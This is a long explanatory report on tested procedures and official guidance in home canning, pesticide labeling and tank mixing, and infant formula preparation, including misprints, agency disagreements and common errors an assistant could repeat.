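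Products in shops change as well. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Home Canning Safety* notes that more bottled lemon and lime juice is now labeled "not from concentrate." Federal rules set a minimum acidity for lemon juice from concentrate but not for other lemon juice, so the center tells canners to buy juice from concentrate. USDA's 1994 recipes call only for bottled lemon juice, so a cook who follows them exactly today could buy juice of uncertain acidity.

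### A probable misprint in the blueberry pie filling

The 1994 recipe for blueberry pie filling uses 3½ teaspoons of bottled lemon juice for one quart and half a cup for seven quarts. These amounts agree, since half a cup divided among seven quarts is about 3.4 teaspoons per quart. According to Healthy Canning, the 2009 and 2015 editions list 3 tablespoons (9 teaspoons) for one quart but still list half a cup for seven. At the new one-quart rate, seven quarts would need about 1.3 cups.

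The larger figure is almost certainly a misprint. A handout from UC ANR (2020), which cites the national center as its source, gives 3½ teaspoons. *Canning Blueberry Pie Filling*, a recipe on the hobby blog Creative Canning, reports that the center confirmed this amount, although it attributes the error to a University of Washington publication. An earlier version of the recipe listed 3 tablespoons, so the mistake also appeared outside the guide.

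This mistake errs on the safe side because extra lemon juice makes the filling more acidic. The reverse error, teaspoons in place of tablespoons, would remove two-thirds of the acid. An assistant that copied the one-quart recipe from the 2015 edition word for word would repeat the misprint.

Comparing the one-quart and seven-quart columns is a useful check, but it cannot always show which amount is right. The 1994 cherry filling has 4 teaspoons of lemon juice for one quart and half a cup for seven, which is again about 3.4 teaspoons per quart. The difference may just be rounding. Only the records of the original tests could show which amount the laboratory used.

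Healthy Canning found another likely error in the mincemeat pie filling recipe, which calls for either 4 pounds of ground beef or 4 pounds of venison plus 1 pound of sausage. *So Easy to Preserve* calls for 5 pounds of beef, which matches the combined weight of the venison and sausage. The 4-pound figure was in the 1994 text and still there in 2015. Healthy Canning does not consider it a safety problem, because less meat makes the filling less dense.

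### The Ball Blue Book dispute

Extension services also recommend some recipes from companies. The best-known are in the *Ball Blue Book*, a guide published since 1909 under the Ball canning jar brand. The company has run a test kitchen since 1976, according to Healthy Canning's *Ball Blue Book*.

Iowa State University Extension and Outreach's *Foods for Iowa 4-H Fairs*, dated January 2020, lists approved recipe sources for exhibits in 4-H, extension's youth program. The list does not include Ball. That August, Iowa State told 4-H members that county fairs would no longer accept food canned from Ball Blue Book recipes. In 2021, according to The Counter's *Can canners still trust the Ball Blue Book*, news spread that Iowa State had stopped recommending the book to any home canner.

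A member of the public copied an email from Iowa State into a question on Ask Extension, *Ball Canning Recipes* (2021). The email acknowledged that Ball had followed USDA guidelines for many years and had tested its recipes since 1976, but said that the company had changed owners several times and that its newer books contained more "gourmet" recipes. Iowa State's first complaint was that food safety experts had asked for test data to verify the safety of the finished products but had received none. It also objected to imprecise measurements, the amounts of sugar and salt, and wordy explanations with mistakes and missing information.

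Some of these complaints are easy to confirm. Healthy Canning found that the 37th edition of the Blue Book omitted the processing time from a rhubarb sauce recipe. John Larsen, a home canner in Utah, told The Counter about Ball recipes that listed fruit in ounces without specifying whether to measure it by weight or volume, or before or after preparing it.

Sarah Francis of Iowa State explained that the university could not vouch for the recipes because Ball had not provided enough research data, but that it was not calling them unsafe. Most questions from canners were about Ball's other books, but Iowa State chose one policy for all the books to keep its advice clear. It advised people who wanted to use other recipes to check them against USDA's recommendations.

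Newell Brands, which owns the Ball home canning line, replied that it was confident in its testing and that it vetted its recipes using standard practices from USDA and the national center. It offered to invite extension leaders to its facility to see how it validates a recipe, as it had done before. It did not tell The Counter what those practices were or share detailed test data.

Tracey Brigman, then interim head of the national center, told The Counter that the center did not advise against Ball's recipes but did not endorse them either, because its staff were not familiar with the company's research and testing methods. Brigman wrote that consumers could ask a private company about its methods but would then have to trust them.

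Iowa State has since returned to recommending the Blue Book. Geiger, in *Trusted Food Preservation Resources*, lists the 37th and 38th editions among the sources that the university's household helpline trusts. The list, which Geiger last reviewed in April 2025, gives no reason for the change and cites no test data from the company. It omits Ball's other cookbooks, which fits Francis's account that most of the concerns were about those books. North Dakota State University also names Ball, alongside USDA and extension, as a source of research-tested recipes, and University of Illinois Extension considers recipes from Ball and several other manufacturers safe.

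The company had revised the book in the meantime. *Safe home canning* (Blakeslee, 2026) reports that the 38th edition, from 2024, removes elderberries canned without added acid and contains a retested elderberry jam. The edition also adds acid to apple recipes and a caution about white peaches to every peach recipe. The company's book is more current than the text of the 2015 USDA guide, at least on elderberries.

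### What "tested" means

"Tested" can mean that someone measured the recipe and has the data, that outsiders can see the data, or that a trusted body vouches for the result. Newell Brands said it had done the tests, but Iowa State wanted to see the results. Most home canners could not judge a heating curve, so they rely on an institution's recommendation.

Ingham told The Counter that a recipe needs laboratory testing, often by published methods, to meet the USDA guide's standard. The tests should include pH and heat penetration. A company could run these tests and keep the results private. Ingham did not know whether Ball was testing its recipes to this standard.

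USDA's canning procedures vary in how much an outsider can check. Toepfer and colleagues published their measurements for vegetables, so a food scientist can follow how they got from those measurements to the printed processing times. For the newer salsas, the guide names the researchers in its acknowledgments but doesn't include their data. Kuhn's team treated missing records as a reason to drop the procedure for summer squash, even if someone had once tested it properly.

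Kuhn's rule is a sensible minimum. A safe processing time depends on sound measurements, and an institution that cannot find them cannot check a suspected misprint or judge whether a new variety of fruit affects the time. Publishing the measurements is better still, because outsiders can then find mistakes. A recommendation adds an organization that will answer questions and issue corrections, but it is only indirect evidence about the tests, as Iowa State's change of position shows. An AI assistant that finds a Blue Book recipe will usually have only such recommendations as evidence.

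### Who can test and revise procedures now

USDA has not replaced the 2015 edition of the guide. *Complete Guide to Home Canning* (2015), Purdue Extension's sales page for the authorized print version, describes that edition as the most up-to-date canning guide available, and the National Center for Home Food Preservation has the same revision online. Earlier editions appeared in 1988, 1989, 1994, 2006 and 2009. The current gap of 11 years is close to the longest so far, the 12 years between 1994 and 2006. Geiger warns that some unofficial print copies sold elsewhere leave out important advice.

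The center posts corrections on its website between editions. Recent additions include the lemon juice notice, a statement on steam canners and a research-based recipe for kombucha. Staff can post a notice quickly if the research already exists, but the center estimates that testing a substitute acid in a recipe takes months to years. Steam canners, which surround the jars with steam instead of boiling water, had been an open question since at least the 1920s, according to Healthy Canning, but were not approved until 2015.

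Andress, the center's first director and one of the guide's three main developers, has retired. Brigman led the center temporarily in 2021, and Carla Schwan, who had recently completed a doctorate and postdoctoral research at Kansas State University, became director in January 2022. Schwan was also appointed as an assistant professor and an extension specialist in food safety.

The center's directors have been University of Georgia faculty, not USDA employees, and the other researchers the 2015 guide credits with tests also worked at universities. USDA has published the guide, helped prepare it and paid for some of the work through grants. Job cuts at USDA would therefore not directly remove the people who test recipes, though they could delay grants or a new edition. Losing a grant could stop the testing even if no one at USDA lost a job. In either case, county extension offices could keep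 handing out existing recipes, because they also receive state and local money.

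## Pesticide labels, which have the force of law

Federal law forbids using a pesticide "in a manner inconsistent with its labeling," so a farmer who ignores the label usually breaks the law, while a home canner who ignores the USDA guide does not. The rule also applies to a homeowner using wasp spray, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers*. An assistant's advice could therefore work in the field and still be illegal to follow.

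### How a label comes to exist

Apart from some exempt products, a company can't sell a pesticide in the United States until EPA has registered it under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act. The company supplies the studies and EPA reviews them. *Avoid Tank Mixing Errors*, a Purdue University guide by Whitford, Olds and colleagues, estimates that discovering, registering and launching a new active ingredient can cost more than $300 million and often takes eight to ten years.

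According to EPA's *About Pesticide Registration*, the agency reviews a pesticide's ingredients, the crop or site where it will be used, and the amount, frequency and timing of use. It estimates the risks to people who apply the product or eat treated food, to wildlife and to water. For food crops it also sets a tolerance, the most residue that may remain in or on the food. EPA can require changes to the label to reduce a risk, and it must approve all the wording before the product goes on sale. It reviews each registration again at least every 15 years.

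Suppose a label allows 1.5 pints per acre on corn, twice a season, up to 30 days before harvest. EPA has evaluated the product on corn at that rate and interval, so the directions fit the definition of a tested procedure. EPA has also seen the company's data. Iowa State wanted such data from the owner of the Ball brand but did not get it.

Canning times are set to kill a fixed proportion of microbes, but EPA approves pesticides by a different standard. Under the U.S. Code's *Environmental Pesticide Control* chapter, EPA decides whether a pesticide poses an unreasonable risk, taking into account its economic, social and environmental costs and benefits. Residues in food have to meet a stricter test, in which EPA does not consider the benefits.

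The law binds users to the *labeling*, which includes the label on the container, booklets that come with the product and most literature that the label refers to. EPA also treats a website as labeling if the label refers to it. *Tank-Mix Information*, a web page from the manufacturer Corteva, lists combinations of active ingredients that users may not mix with the company's herbicide ingredient Rinskor. An assistant that had only the container label could miss such a list.

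After a company voluntarily revises a label, it can generally keep selling containers with the old version for 18 months. Two jugs on the same shelf may carry different directions, so the newest label an assistant finds online may not match the one on the farmer's jug.

The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Pesticide Product Labeling Interpretations* (2025) distinguishes mandatory statements, such as a limit of two applications per season, from advisory ones, which begin with phrases like "for best results." An assistant that paraphrased the limit as "two applications are recommended" would present a legal requirement as a suggestion.

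### Lawful departures from the printed directions

The statute's definition of inconsistent use has several exceptions. They work like the permitted changes in a canning recipe, except that they apply to nearly every product:

- A user may apply a lower dose, a weaker mixture or fewer treatments than the label specifies, unless the label prohibits it.
- A user may treat a pest that the label doesn't list, as long as the label lists the crop or site and does not restrict the product to named pests.
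- A user may choose another method of application, unless the label prohibits that method or allows only the methods it lists.
- A user may mix pesticides with fertilizer, unless the label prohibits it.

EPA's answers show how the exceptions work. If a block of rat poison is scored into 2-ounce pieces, a user who finds 2 ounces too much may break them up further. But a homeowner may not put mothballs along a fence to keep cats away, because the labels specify use in airtight containers and storage closets. Targeting an unlisted pest would not by itself make this use illegal.

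Deciding whether a label lists a site can take some interpretation. California's regulators read "deciduous fruit such as apples, peaches, and pears" as examples, so a grower could treat plums, but they read "deciduous orchards, apples and pears" as a complete list. EPA classes sod as an agricultural crop, so a sod farmer may not use a product whose label lists ornamental turf on golf courses and in parks.

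These exceptions make a use legal, but they do not show that it will work. A lower dose generally exposes people and wildlife to less than EPA assessed, so the safety review still gives some assurance. But there may be no test of whether that dose kills the weed. The *Choice Salsa* cook can swap one pepper for another because the university tested the salsa with different peppers, while a farmer who halves a herbicide rate has no such test to rely on. Disinfectants are a special case because too weak a dose can leave germs alive, and California notes that the labels of many public health products prohibit reduced doses.

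People can use these exceptions or recommend them to others without a permit, although EPA does not allow sellers to promote products for unlisted uses against human pathogens. An assistant that deferred strictly to the label would give only the printed directions. One that deferred to the law as a whole could also tell the farmer about a permitted lower rate, and should add that the label does not guarantee results at that rate.

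### When the answer depends on the state

States can be stricter than EPA. For example, a state could ban using a product below its labeled rate, which federal law normally allows. California lets growers spray a more concentrated mixture than the label specifies, but only if a current printed extension guideline from the University of California recommends it for that formulation and crop. A newsletter from a local farm adviser is not enough.

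A state can also add uses to a federal label through a *special local need* registration if it shows that no suitable registered product is sufficiently available for a pest problem in the state. EPA's *Guidance on FIFRA 24(c) Registrations* (2020) lists a new crop, a new pest, a changed rate and different timing as possible reasons, but a cheaper product generally does not qualify. EPA has 90 days to object. States must use a separate part of the law to restrict a use, a distinction that AAPCO's *2025 Annual State Letter* (2025) repeats for state regulators.

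According to the Georgia Department of Agriculture's *FIFRA Section 24c Special Local Need*, the extra label for these registrations is valid only in the state that issued it, and the user must have a copy. An assistant could therefore misstate the law by quoting a genuine Georgia label to a farmer in Alabama.

### Mixtures that nobody has tested

The farmer with two herbicides has a harder question, because EPA mostly reviews one product at a time. According to Whitford and colleagues, companies test their products with others that growers are likely to mix them with, but they cannot test every mixture. A hundred products would make 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 sets of three, without counting differences in rates or water.

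EPA used to require companies to submit compatibility data, and residue data for food crops, before it approved a label that recommended a mixture. *PRN 82-1* (1982), a notice still on EPA's website, dropped both as routine requirements. EPA explained that years of data and field experience had shown that pesticides were unlikely to strengthen each other's effects and that residues stayed within tolerances. It told companies to satisfy themselves that their mixtures would cause no problems. Even when a label recommends a mixture, EPA's approval may therefore rest partly on general experience rather than on data it has reviewed for that mixture.

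The same notice explains why farmers can use mixtures that no label mentions. The statute's exception covers mixing pesticides with fertilizer, but EPA interprets it to also allow recommending mixtures of pesticides if both labels list the crop or site, neither prohibits the mixture, and the spray contains at least as much water as required for the product that needs more. Washington State University's *Tank Mixing Pesticides* warns that EPA has not reviewed the effectiveness or hazards of mixtures that appear on no federal label, and that the user bears the risk.

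Some mixtures are illegal even though neither label mentions them. Two products with the same active ingredient can together exceed the maximum dose, which California treats as a violation. The state also describes two labels that nobody can follow at once, because one forbids gloves during handling and the other requires chemical-resistant gloves. *Ensuring Pesticide Compatibility in Tank Mixes*, a University of Florida guide by Bultemeier, Carter and Sperry, gives the example of one product that allows at most 20 gallons of spray mix and another that requires at least 50.

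The Extension Foundation uses "Are tank mixes always allowed under pesticide labels?" as a trap question for testing AI models. In the United States, they are not always allowed, but many mixtures are legal even if the label doesn't explicitly permit them.

Canada has the opposite default. Under Health Canada's *Tank Mix Labelling* (2025), a farmer may not mix products whose labels contain no guidance on mixing. Mixing is allowed if one label names the other product as a partner, or if both labels, not just one, carry a general statement that allows it.

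A 2009 policy had allowed growers to use unlisted mixtures if they followed the directions for each product. Health Canada (2025) required users to follow the new guidance from December 20, 2025, and gave extension services until the same date to update their material. An assistant that had learned from older Canadian pages could recommend a mixture that was allowed when the page was published but is now illegal. Two products with the same wording on mixing could be legal to combine in North Dakota but not across the border in Manitoba.

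### Mixing order

Extension services fill part of the gap with general rules on the order for adding products. The rules depend on the *formulation*, the physical form in which the company sells the active ingredient. Water-dispersible granules, for example, break up into tiny particles in water, while an emulsifiable concentrate is an oily liquid that forms droplets.

Whitford and colleagues explain that if the oily product goes in first, it floats, and the granules then fall through a layer of oil that coats them and keeps water out of their pores. The granules stay in lumps that settle in the tank or clog the nozzles. If the granules go in first and have time to break up, the oil does much less harm. The guide recommends filling the tank halfway with water before adding anything and waiting three to five minutes after each dry product. Dry products need longer in cold water. One reviewer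 of the guide found that ammonium sulfate, a common additive, took 22 minutes to dissolve at 40°F.

The published mixing orders differ, however. The table compares the Florida guide with Weisbrod and Puckett's *Testing Pesticide Mixtures for Compatibility*, from Nebraska, and a University of Vermont handout (2024) that draws on Purdue's work. The table leaves out some minor additives.

| Step | Florida | Nebraska | Vermont |
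|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ammonium sulfate | Water-soluble packets | Water-soluble bags |
| 2 | Soluble powders and granules | Wettable powders | Other dry products |
| 3 | Other dry products | Dusts and dispersible granules | Ammonium sulfate |
| 4 | Flowable liquids, including microcapsules | Flowable liquids | Liquids with suspended particles, including microcapsules |
| 5 | Emulsifiable concentrates | Emulsifiable concentrates | Emulsifiable concentrates and solutions |
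| 6 | Solutions | Microcapsules | Spray additives |
| 7 | Surfactants and oils | Surfactants and oils | Micronutrients and liquid fertilizer |

All three publications put granules before an emulsifiable concentrate. For microcapsules and an emulsifiable concentrate, the Nebraska order is the reverse of the other two. All three tell farmers to follow the label if it gives a mixing order. An assistant that merged the lists could produce an order that no university had published, so it would do better to choose one list, name it and tell the farmer to check the labels first.

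### What a jar test can show

The usual next step is a jar test of the actual mixture. Weisbrod and Puckett tell the farmer to put on the protective equipment the labels require, then fill a small jar a third to half full with water from the source that will supply the tank. The farmer adds each product in order and in proportion, shaking the jar each time, then tops it up and leaves it for about 30 minutes. Layers, lumps or gel mean the products are physically incompatible.

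The test can reveal differences between similar products. Weisbrod and Puckett report that the ester form of the herbicide 2,4-D mixes well with a 28 percent nitrogen fertilizer solution, while the amine form turns it into something like mayonnaise. A farmer who discovers this in a jar loses a few milliliters of herbicide instead of a tankful.

A mixture that looks fine in a jar test may still be illegal or fail in the field. Atrazine, for instance, makes the herbicide glyphosate less effective, and the loss may not be visible in the jar. The test also doesn't show whether a mixture will injure the crop. Bultemeier and colleagues describe how organophosphate insecticides weaken corn's defenses, so that a herbicide normally safe on corn can damage it.

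Weisbrod and Puckett recommend spraying a small plot before treating the whole field to look for these hidden effects. The plot can reveal scorched leaves or surviving weeds, but not how much residue will remain at harvest. Its result may not hold elsewhere, since a mixture's safety can depend on the fruit variety, growth stage and weather, according to *Tank Mixes*, a Washington State University page for fruit growers. Manufacturers also change a product's inactive ingredients without changing its name, so both the Nebraska and Purdue guides recommend testing familiar mixtures again.

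Farmers can use a jar test to see whether a mixture gels before they spray it. Home canners have no similar check, because botulinum toxin may leave no sign in the food. An assistant that isn't sure whether two products will mix can describe the jar test to the farmer, provided it explains that passing the test rules out only physical problems.

### Working out how much to add

Even a farmer with one product and a clear label has to do some arithmetic. Suppose the label gives a maximum of 1.5 pints per acre, the sprayer applies 15 gallons of spray per acre, and the tank holds 200 gallons:

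**Area per tank = 200 ÷ 15 = 13.3 acres**

**Product per tank = 13.3 × 1.5 = 20 pints, or 2.5 gallons**

The label doesn't have to print the 20 pints, because the company doesn't know the size of the tank or the output of the sprayer. The statute allows for this. Its definition of a pesticide producer excludes people who dilute a pesticide for their own use according to the label. Even an assistant that deferred strictly to the label would have to do the calculation or leave it to the farmer. The calculation keeps the rate EPA approved, so it isn't synthesis, and ordinary software can check the result.

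The same calculation gives the proportions for a jar test. A 100-gallon batch would contain 10 pints, or 1.25 gallons, of the product. In a common type of test kit, 1 milliliter stands for 1 gallon, so the farmer would put 1.25 milliliters in a 100-milliliter jar.

The operator has to measure the sprayer's output. In Texas A&M AgriLife Extension's *Pressurized Sprayer calibration* (2020), the operator times a drive over a marked course, then catches the spray for the same number of seconds. The example sprayer applies 21.78 gallons per acre, so its 25-gallon tank covers 1.15 acres and needs 1.725 pints of pesticide at the same rate of 1.5 pints per acre.

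A wrong figure for the sprayer's output changes the dose even if the arithmetic is correct. If the sprayer with the 200-gallon tank applied 20 gallons per acre instead of 15, the tank would cover only 10 acres, and the 20 pints would come to 2 pints per acre, a third more than the label allows. If it applied only 12 gallons per acre, the dose would fall to 1.2 pints per acre, which would usually be legal but might not control the weeds. An assistant that asks how the farmer measured the output may prevent a larger error than one that only checks the multiplication.

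Adding a second herbicide can also change the answer. If its label requires at least 20 gallons of water per acre, the whole tank must meet that minimum under EPA's rule for mixtures. The farmer would need to adjust the sprayer to apply 20 gallons per acre. The tank would then cover 10 acres, so the right amount of the first herbicide would be 15 pints instead of 20.

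## Infant formula and official procedures that disagree

A farmer can defer to the pesticide label because it is legally binding. Parents who mix powdered infant formula also have a label, but national health agencies disagree on how hot the water should be, and some of their advice departs from the label. The agencies do agree that parents should measure the powder and water as the label directs.

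### The right strength

The amounts on the label fit the definition of a tested procedure. US rules require formula to contain 30 nutrients, with a minimum for each and a maximum for some, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Is Homemade Baby Formula Safe?* (2026). The academy also says that every formula FDA reviews has been shown to support good growth. The baby gets those nutrient levels only if the parent mixes powder and water in the stated ratio.

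According to CDC's *Infant Formula Preparation and Storage*, too little water in formula makes a baby's kidneys and digestive system work too hard and can cause dehydration, while too much can leave the baby short of nutrients. *Variability and error in measurement of infant formula powder and water* (Rosenkranz, Gonzalez-Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) lists more serious effects. Formula that is too strong can raise the sodium in a baby's blood too high, and over months it may lead to obesity. Formula that is too weak can cause diarrhea, water intoxication and death.

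Scoops differ between products, so a parent can't carry the ratio from one can to another. Love and Care, a formula in Rosenkranz and colleagues' study, has an 8.8-gram scoop for 2 fluid ounces, or about 60 milliliters. The instructions in HiPP's *How to make up a baby bottle*, from a brand sold in the UK, use 30 milliliters per scoop. For 180 milliliters of water, the calculations are:

**Love and Care, own ratio: 180 ÷ 60 = 3 scoops, or 26.4 grams of powder**

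**Love and Care, HiPP's ratio: 180 ÷ 30 = 6 scoops, or 52.8 grams of powder**

The second bottle has twice the powder it should. The opposite mistake, using three scoops of HiPP instead of six, makes the formula half as strong as intended. An assistant could make either mistake by combining two accurate web pages, so it has to check that the ratio and the scoop belong to the same product.

### How accurately caregivers measure

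Even with the right instructions, many caregivers measure formula inaccurately. Rosenkranz and colleagues asked 84 caregivers of formula-fed babies in Kansas and Nevada to measure powder and water for 4-ounce and 7-ounce bottles. Each used their own products and then a standard set, and the researchers weighed the results to a hundredth of a gram.

The powder was off by 9.0 percent on average and the water by 4.4 percent. Together they put the strength off by an average of 13.0 percent, and two-thirds of the participants made at least one error of 10 percent or more. Errors in strength ranged from 69 percent too weak to 125 percent too strong. Most made the formula too strong. The 13 percent average counts errors in both directions, so it doesn't mean the typical bottle was 13 percent too strong.

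Some caregivers used heaping scoops, and a few lost count. A trained assistant who leveled each scoop came within about 1 percent of the right amount of powder, but used about 18 percent too much when packing it down. Caregivers did worse with their own products than with an unfamiliar set, perhaps because they measured from habit.

The 7-ounce bottle needs three and a half scoops, and the average error in the amount of powder was 36 percent larger than for the 4-ounce bottle. The parent making a 5-ounce bottle would also need a half-scoop, so making 6 ounces with three level scoops would probably be more accurate.

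### Bacteria in the powder

Manufacturers can't make powdered formula sterile with current methods. They heat-treat the ingredients, but bacteria can get in afterward from the factory or from nutrients added late in the process. The two main concerns are *Salmonella* and *Cronobacter sakazakii*, a bacterium that can survive in dry powder for more than a year. Both can also enter the formula from hands, bottles or counters at home.

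Contamination of powdered formula is usually light. The World Health Organization's guideline *Safe preparation, storage and handling of powdered infant formula* (2007) cites surveys that found *Cronobacter* in 3 to 14 percent of samples, at 0.36 to 66 cells per 100 grams. *Reconstituting Powdered Infant Formula* (Campbell and Soboleva, 2015), a review for New Zealand's health ministry, reports that some later surveys found no *Cronobacter*, including one of 719 samples in Ireland.

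Any bacteria in the powder can multiply once it is mixed with water. *Inactivation kinetics of Cronobacter sakazakii and Salmonella enterica* (Kaur, Fay and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which *Cronobacter* doubled about every 40 minutes in formula at 22°C (72°F). At that rate, one cell becomes eight in two hours and about 4,000 in eight hours. WHO and CDC both tell parents to use or refrigerate a bottle within two hours.

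Infections are rare but severe. US health departments reported two to four infant cases a year from 2015 to 2018, according to *Infant burn injuries related to water heating for powdered infant formula preparation* (Chiang, Anstey and colleagues, 2023). Food Manufacturing's *Improving Preparation Instructions Can Help Combat Deadly Bacteria in Powdered Baby Formula* (2025) gives an estimate of 18 infections a year. Campbell and Soboleva report that about 27 percent of the newborns in a group of 67 confirmed cases died. Babies under two months, premature babies and those with weak immune systems face the greatest risk.

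### How hot the water should be

WHO tells parents to mix the powder with water at 70°C (158°F) or hotter, to kill bacteria in it, and to cool the bottle before feeding. The UK National Health Service's *How to make up baby formula* gives the same temperature for all babies. In the United States, the CDC recommends hot water only for high-risk babies, as does the FDA's *Cronobacter sakazakii*.

Australia and New Zealand tell parents to boil the water but let it cool before adding the powder. The Australian instructions come from *How to make baby formula* on Pregnancy, Birth and Baby, a government site, and the New Zealand ones come from KidsHealth, a site for parents.

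| Source | Which babies | Water when the powder goes in |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | All | At least 70°C, no more than 30 minutes after boiling |
| NHS | All | At least 70°C, from at least 1 liter boiled no more than 30 minutes earlier |
| CDC | High-risk | Boiled, then left for about 5 minutes |
| CDC | Most others | As the label directs |
| FDA | High-risk | At least 70°C, if the parent can't use sterile ready-to-feed formula |
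| Pregnancy, Birth and Baby | All | Boiled, then cooled to lukewarm or room temperature |
| KidsHealth | Under 6 months | Boiled, then cooled and kept in the fridge for up to 24 hours |

Labels also vary. Chiang and colleagues found that US manufacturers warn that the powder isn't sterile but give no directions for mixing it with water at 70°C. They generally tell parents to ask the baby's doctor whether to use boiled and cooled water. The UK manufacturer Kendamil repeats the NHS steps in *What is the safest way to prepare formula?* The advice to follow the label can therefore lead parents to use hot water in one country and cool water in another.

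Part of the confusion is that boiling has two purposes. Boiling kills germs in the water, even if the parent lets it cool before mixing, but only water that is still hot can kill germs in the powder. When tap water may be unsafe in an emergency, CDC advises most parents to boil it and cool it to room temperature, but it advises parents of high-risk babies to mix the powder while the water is hot.

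The "30 minutes" in the instructions is easy to misread too. WHO and the NHS mean it as a maximum, so that the water stays hot. Campbell and Soboleva quote older advice from the American Academy of Pediatrics to let boiled water cool for 30 minutes to room temperature. The temperature after 30 minutes also depends on volume. A liter of boiled water averaged above 70°C, but 250 milliliters fell to about 50°C. An assistant that left out "at least 1 liter" when shortening the NHS steps could lead a parent to use water that is too cool.

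### Why the agencies disagree

The agencies had much of the same evidence. WHO based its advice on a model it developed with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Britain's Food Standards Agency later ran the model for different water temperatures, and Campbell and Soboleva report the results. If the formula was cooled rapidly and fed within two hours, a baby's exposure to *Cronobacter* was highest with water at 50°C. It was about 1.5 times lower at 20 or 40°C, nearly 6 times lower at 60°C and more than 100,000 times lower at 70°C.

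An assistant that averaged the temperatures in the WHO and Australian instructions would recommend water at roughly 50°C, which is about the worst choice. Water that warm is too cool to kill the bacteria but leaves the formula close to the 37 to 43°C range in which they grow fastest.

Campbell and Soboleva accepted that 70°C water gave the largest reduction, but still recommended room-temperature water for healthy, full-term babies. Most parents in a UK study had trouble judging when water was at 70°C. They let it cool for 52 minutes on average, and only 15 percent of feeds used water that had cooled for less than half an hour. Campbell and Soboleva preferred the simpler rule of using cooled water and feeding the baby immediately, which they also argued was safer than mixing at 70°C and storing the bottle. The model doesn't support that comparison for *Cronobacter*, because hot water kept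 its advantage even after storage.

Burns are another reason for caution. Chiang and colleagues searched records of 44,395 injuries to children under 18 months treated at a sample of about 100 US emergency departments from 2017 to 2019. They found seven burns from heating water for formula. Three of the children were hospitalized and none died. Another 238 burns might have had the same cause, but the records were too brief to tell. If all of them did, the national total would be about 1,706 over three years. The researchers thought the true number was far lower, although the seven confirmed cases came from only a small share of hospitals.

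Hot water can also damage nutrients. A European society of pediatric specialists and the French food safety agency objected to WHO's advice partly because some vitamins lose 10 to 25 percent of their content, according to *Application of evidence on probiotics, prebiotics and synbiotics by food industry* (2014). Campbell and Soboleva cite a review of 40 studies in which briefly heating milk to 72°C had little effect on its overall nutritional value. This is only partly reassuring because formula may be a baby's entire diet. FDA warns that some specialty formulas lose nutrients above 100°F (38°C), so parents should pay particular attention to the labels on these formulas.

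The US split by risk group is a reasonable response to these trade-offs. In a review of cases from 1958 to 2010, 99 percent of otherwise healthy infants with severe *Cronobacter* infections were under three months old. Hot water offers an older, healthy baby little extra protection but still carries a risk of burns. A universal rule like the NHS's is easier to remember and protects babies whose parents don't know their child is at higher risk.

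Storage advice differs for similar reasons. WHO, CDC and FDA allow prepared formula to be kept in the refrigerator for 24 hours, while Campbell and Soboleva suggested four hours. In one New Zealand survey, more than a third of household refrigerators were above 6°C, warm enough for *Cronobacter* to grow slowly.

### How well 70°C works in a bottle

Research since the WHO guideline suggests that 70°C water is less effective than the model implies. Kaur and colleagues, from the FDA and the Illinois Institute of Technology, added *Cronobacter* or *Salmonella* to milk-based and soy-based powders. They mixed one or four scoops with water at five temperatures and left the bottles on a counter to cool.

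Contact with the powder and bottle cooled the water at once. In one-scoop bottles, 70°C water dropped to between 52 and 63°C. The researchers reported that it typically killed 99 to 99.9 percent of the bacteria. Water at 85 or 100°C killed more than 99.99 percent, though bacterial counts later rose again in some bottles. After a further 24 hours at 25°C, every sample, whatever its initial water temperature, had at least 100 million bacteria per milliliter.

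The team used millions of bacteria per gram, far more than real powder contains. At the highest level found in WHO's surveys, an 8.8-gram scoop would hold about six cells, and killing 99 percent of them would leave a survivor in roughly one bottle in 17. Most contaminated powder has fewer cells. But Losio, Pavoni and colleagues (2018) started with low levels of both bacteria and still found survivors after mixing at 70°C (*Preparation of Powdered Infant Formula*).

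WHO and the NHS tell parents to cool the bottle under running water, which may let more bacteria survive. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment in which water at 73.8°C killed more than 99.999 percent of *Cronobacter* when the bottle cooled on its own, but a much smaller share when the researchers cooled it quickly. Pakola's canning jars likewise received much of their heat treatment after the burner was off. Still, an assistant shouldn't drop the rapid cooling step on its own initiative, because a bottle that cools slowly spends longer at temperatures where any surviving bacteria can multiply.

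Many formula machines do not heat water to 70°C. Researchers at Swansea University recruited 200 UK parents of babies under a year old to measure water temperatures at home, and analyzed results from 143 of them. Only 11 of 74 preparation machines produced water above 70°C, compared with 54 of 69 kettles, according to Food Safety News' *Study Raises Infant Formula Preparation Concerns*. The temperatures alone don't show how many babies became ill. The NHS advises checking a machine with a food thermometer and not using it if the water is below 70°C.

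The article also wrongly converts the average 9°C gap between machines and kettles to 48.2°F, an error an assistant could easily repeat. The 48.2°F figure is the equivalent of a temperature of 9°C, whereas a difference of 9°C is 16.2°F.

### Botulinum spores and the ByHeart outbreak

No version of these instructions protects a baby from *C. botulinum* spores in the powder. By the canning formula, killing 90 percent of them at 70°C would take about 19 days. The exact number is unreliable because 70°C is far below the temperatures in the original experiments. But even boiling water takes hours to kill the spores, and a bottle stays hot for only minutes. WHO also notes that 70°C water may activate bacterial spores, which is one of its reasons for the two-hour limit.

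Feeding the bottle promptly does not remove the danger either, because swallowed spores can grow in the baby's gut. CDC described an outbreak from ByHeart powdered formula as the first of infant botulism linked to formula. The outbreak sickened 48 babies in 17 states from December 2023 on, according to the American Hospital Association's *CDC says infant botulism outbreak is over* (2026). All needed hospital care, but none died. ByHeart recalled all its formula in November 2025. FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) classifies 28 of the cases as confirmed and 20 as probable.

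FDA has not found the root cause. In June 2026 it began announcing findings on a second outbreak, linked to formula from Nara Organics. An FAO and WHO expert group met that month to review the hazards in powdered formula and concluded that preparation advice designed for *Cronobacter* and *Salmonella* may not adequately address botulism, as Food Safety Magazine's *FAO/WHO Experts Recommend Updating Codex Powdered Infant Formula Guidance* (2026) reports.

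A parent with a can of ByHeart formula needed to know about the recall, and better mixing instructions would not have helped. An assistant without access to current recall notices could give that parent the correct ratio and water temperature for a product that nobody should use.

### Homemade formula and the 2022 shortage

The authorities agree that parents should not use homemade formula. FDA's *Infant Formula Information for Parents & Caregivers* tells parents not to make it or feed it to infants. FDA has not evaluated the recipes, and it has received reports of babies who needed hospital treatment for nutritional deficiencies after drinking homemade formula. The American Academy of Pediatrics describes cases of low calcium and of rickets, a bone disease, from lack of vitamin D.

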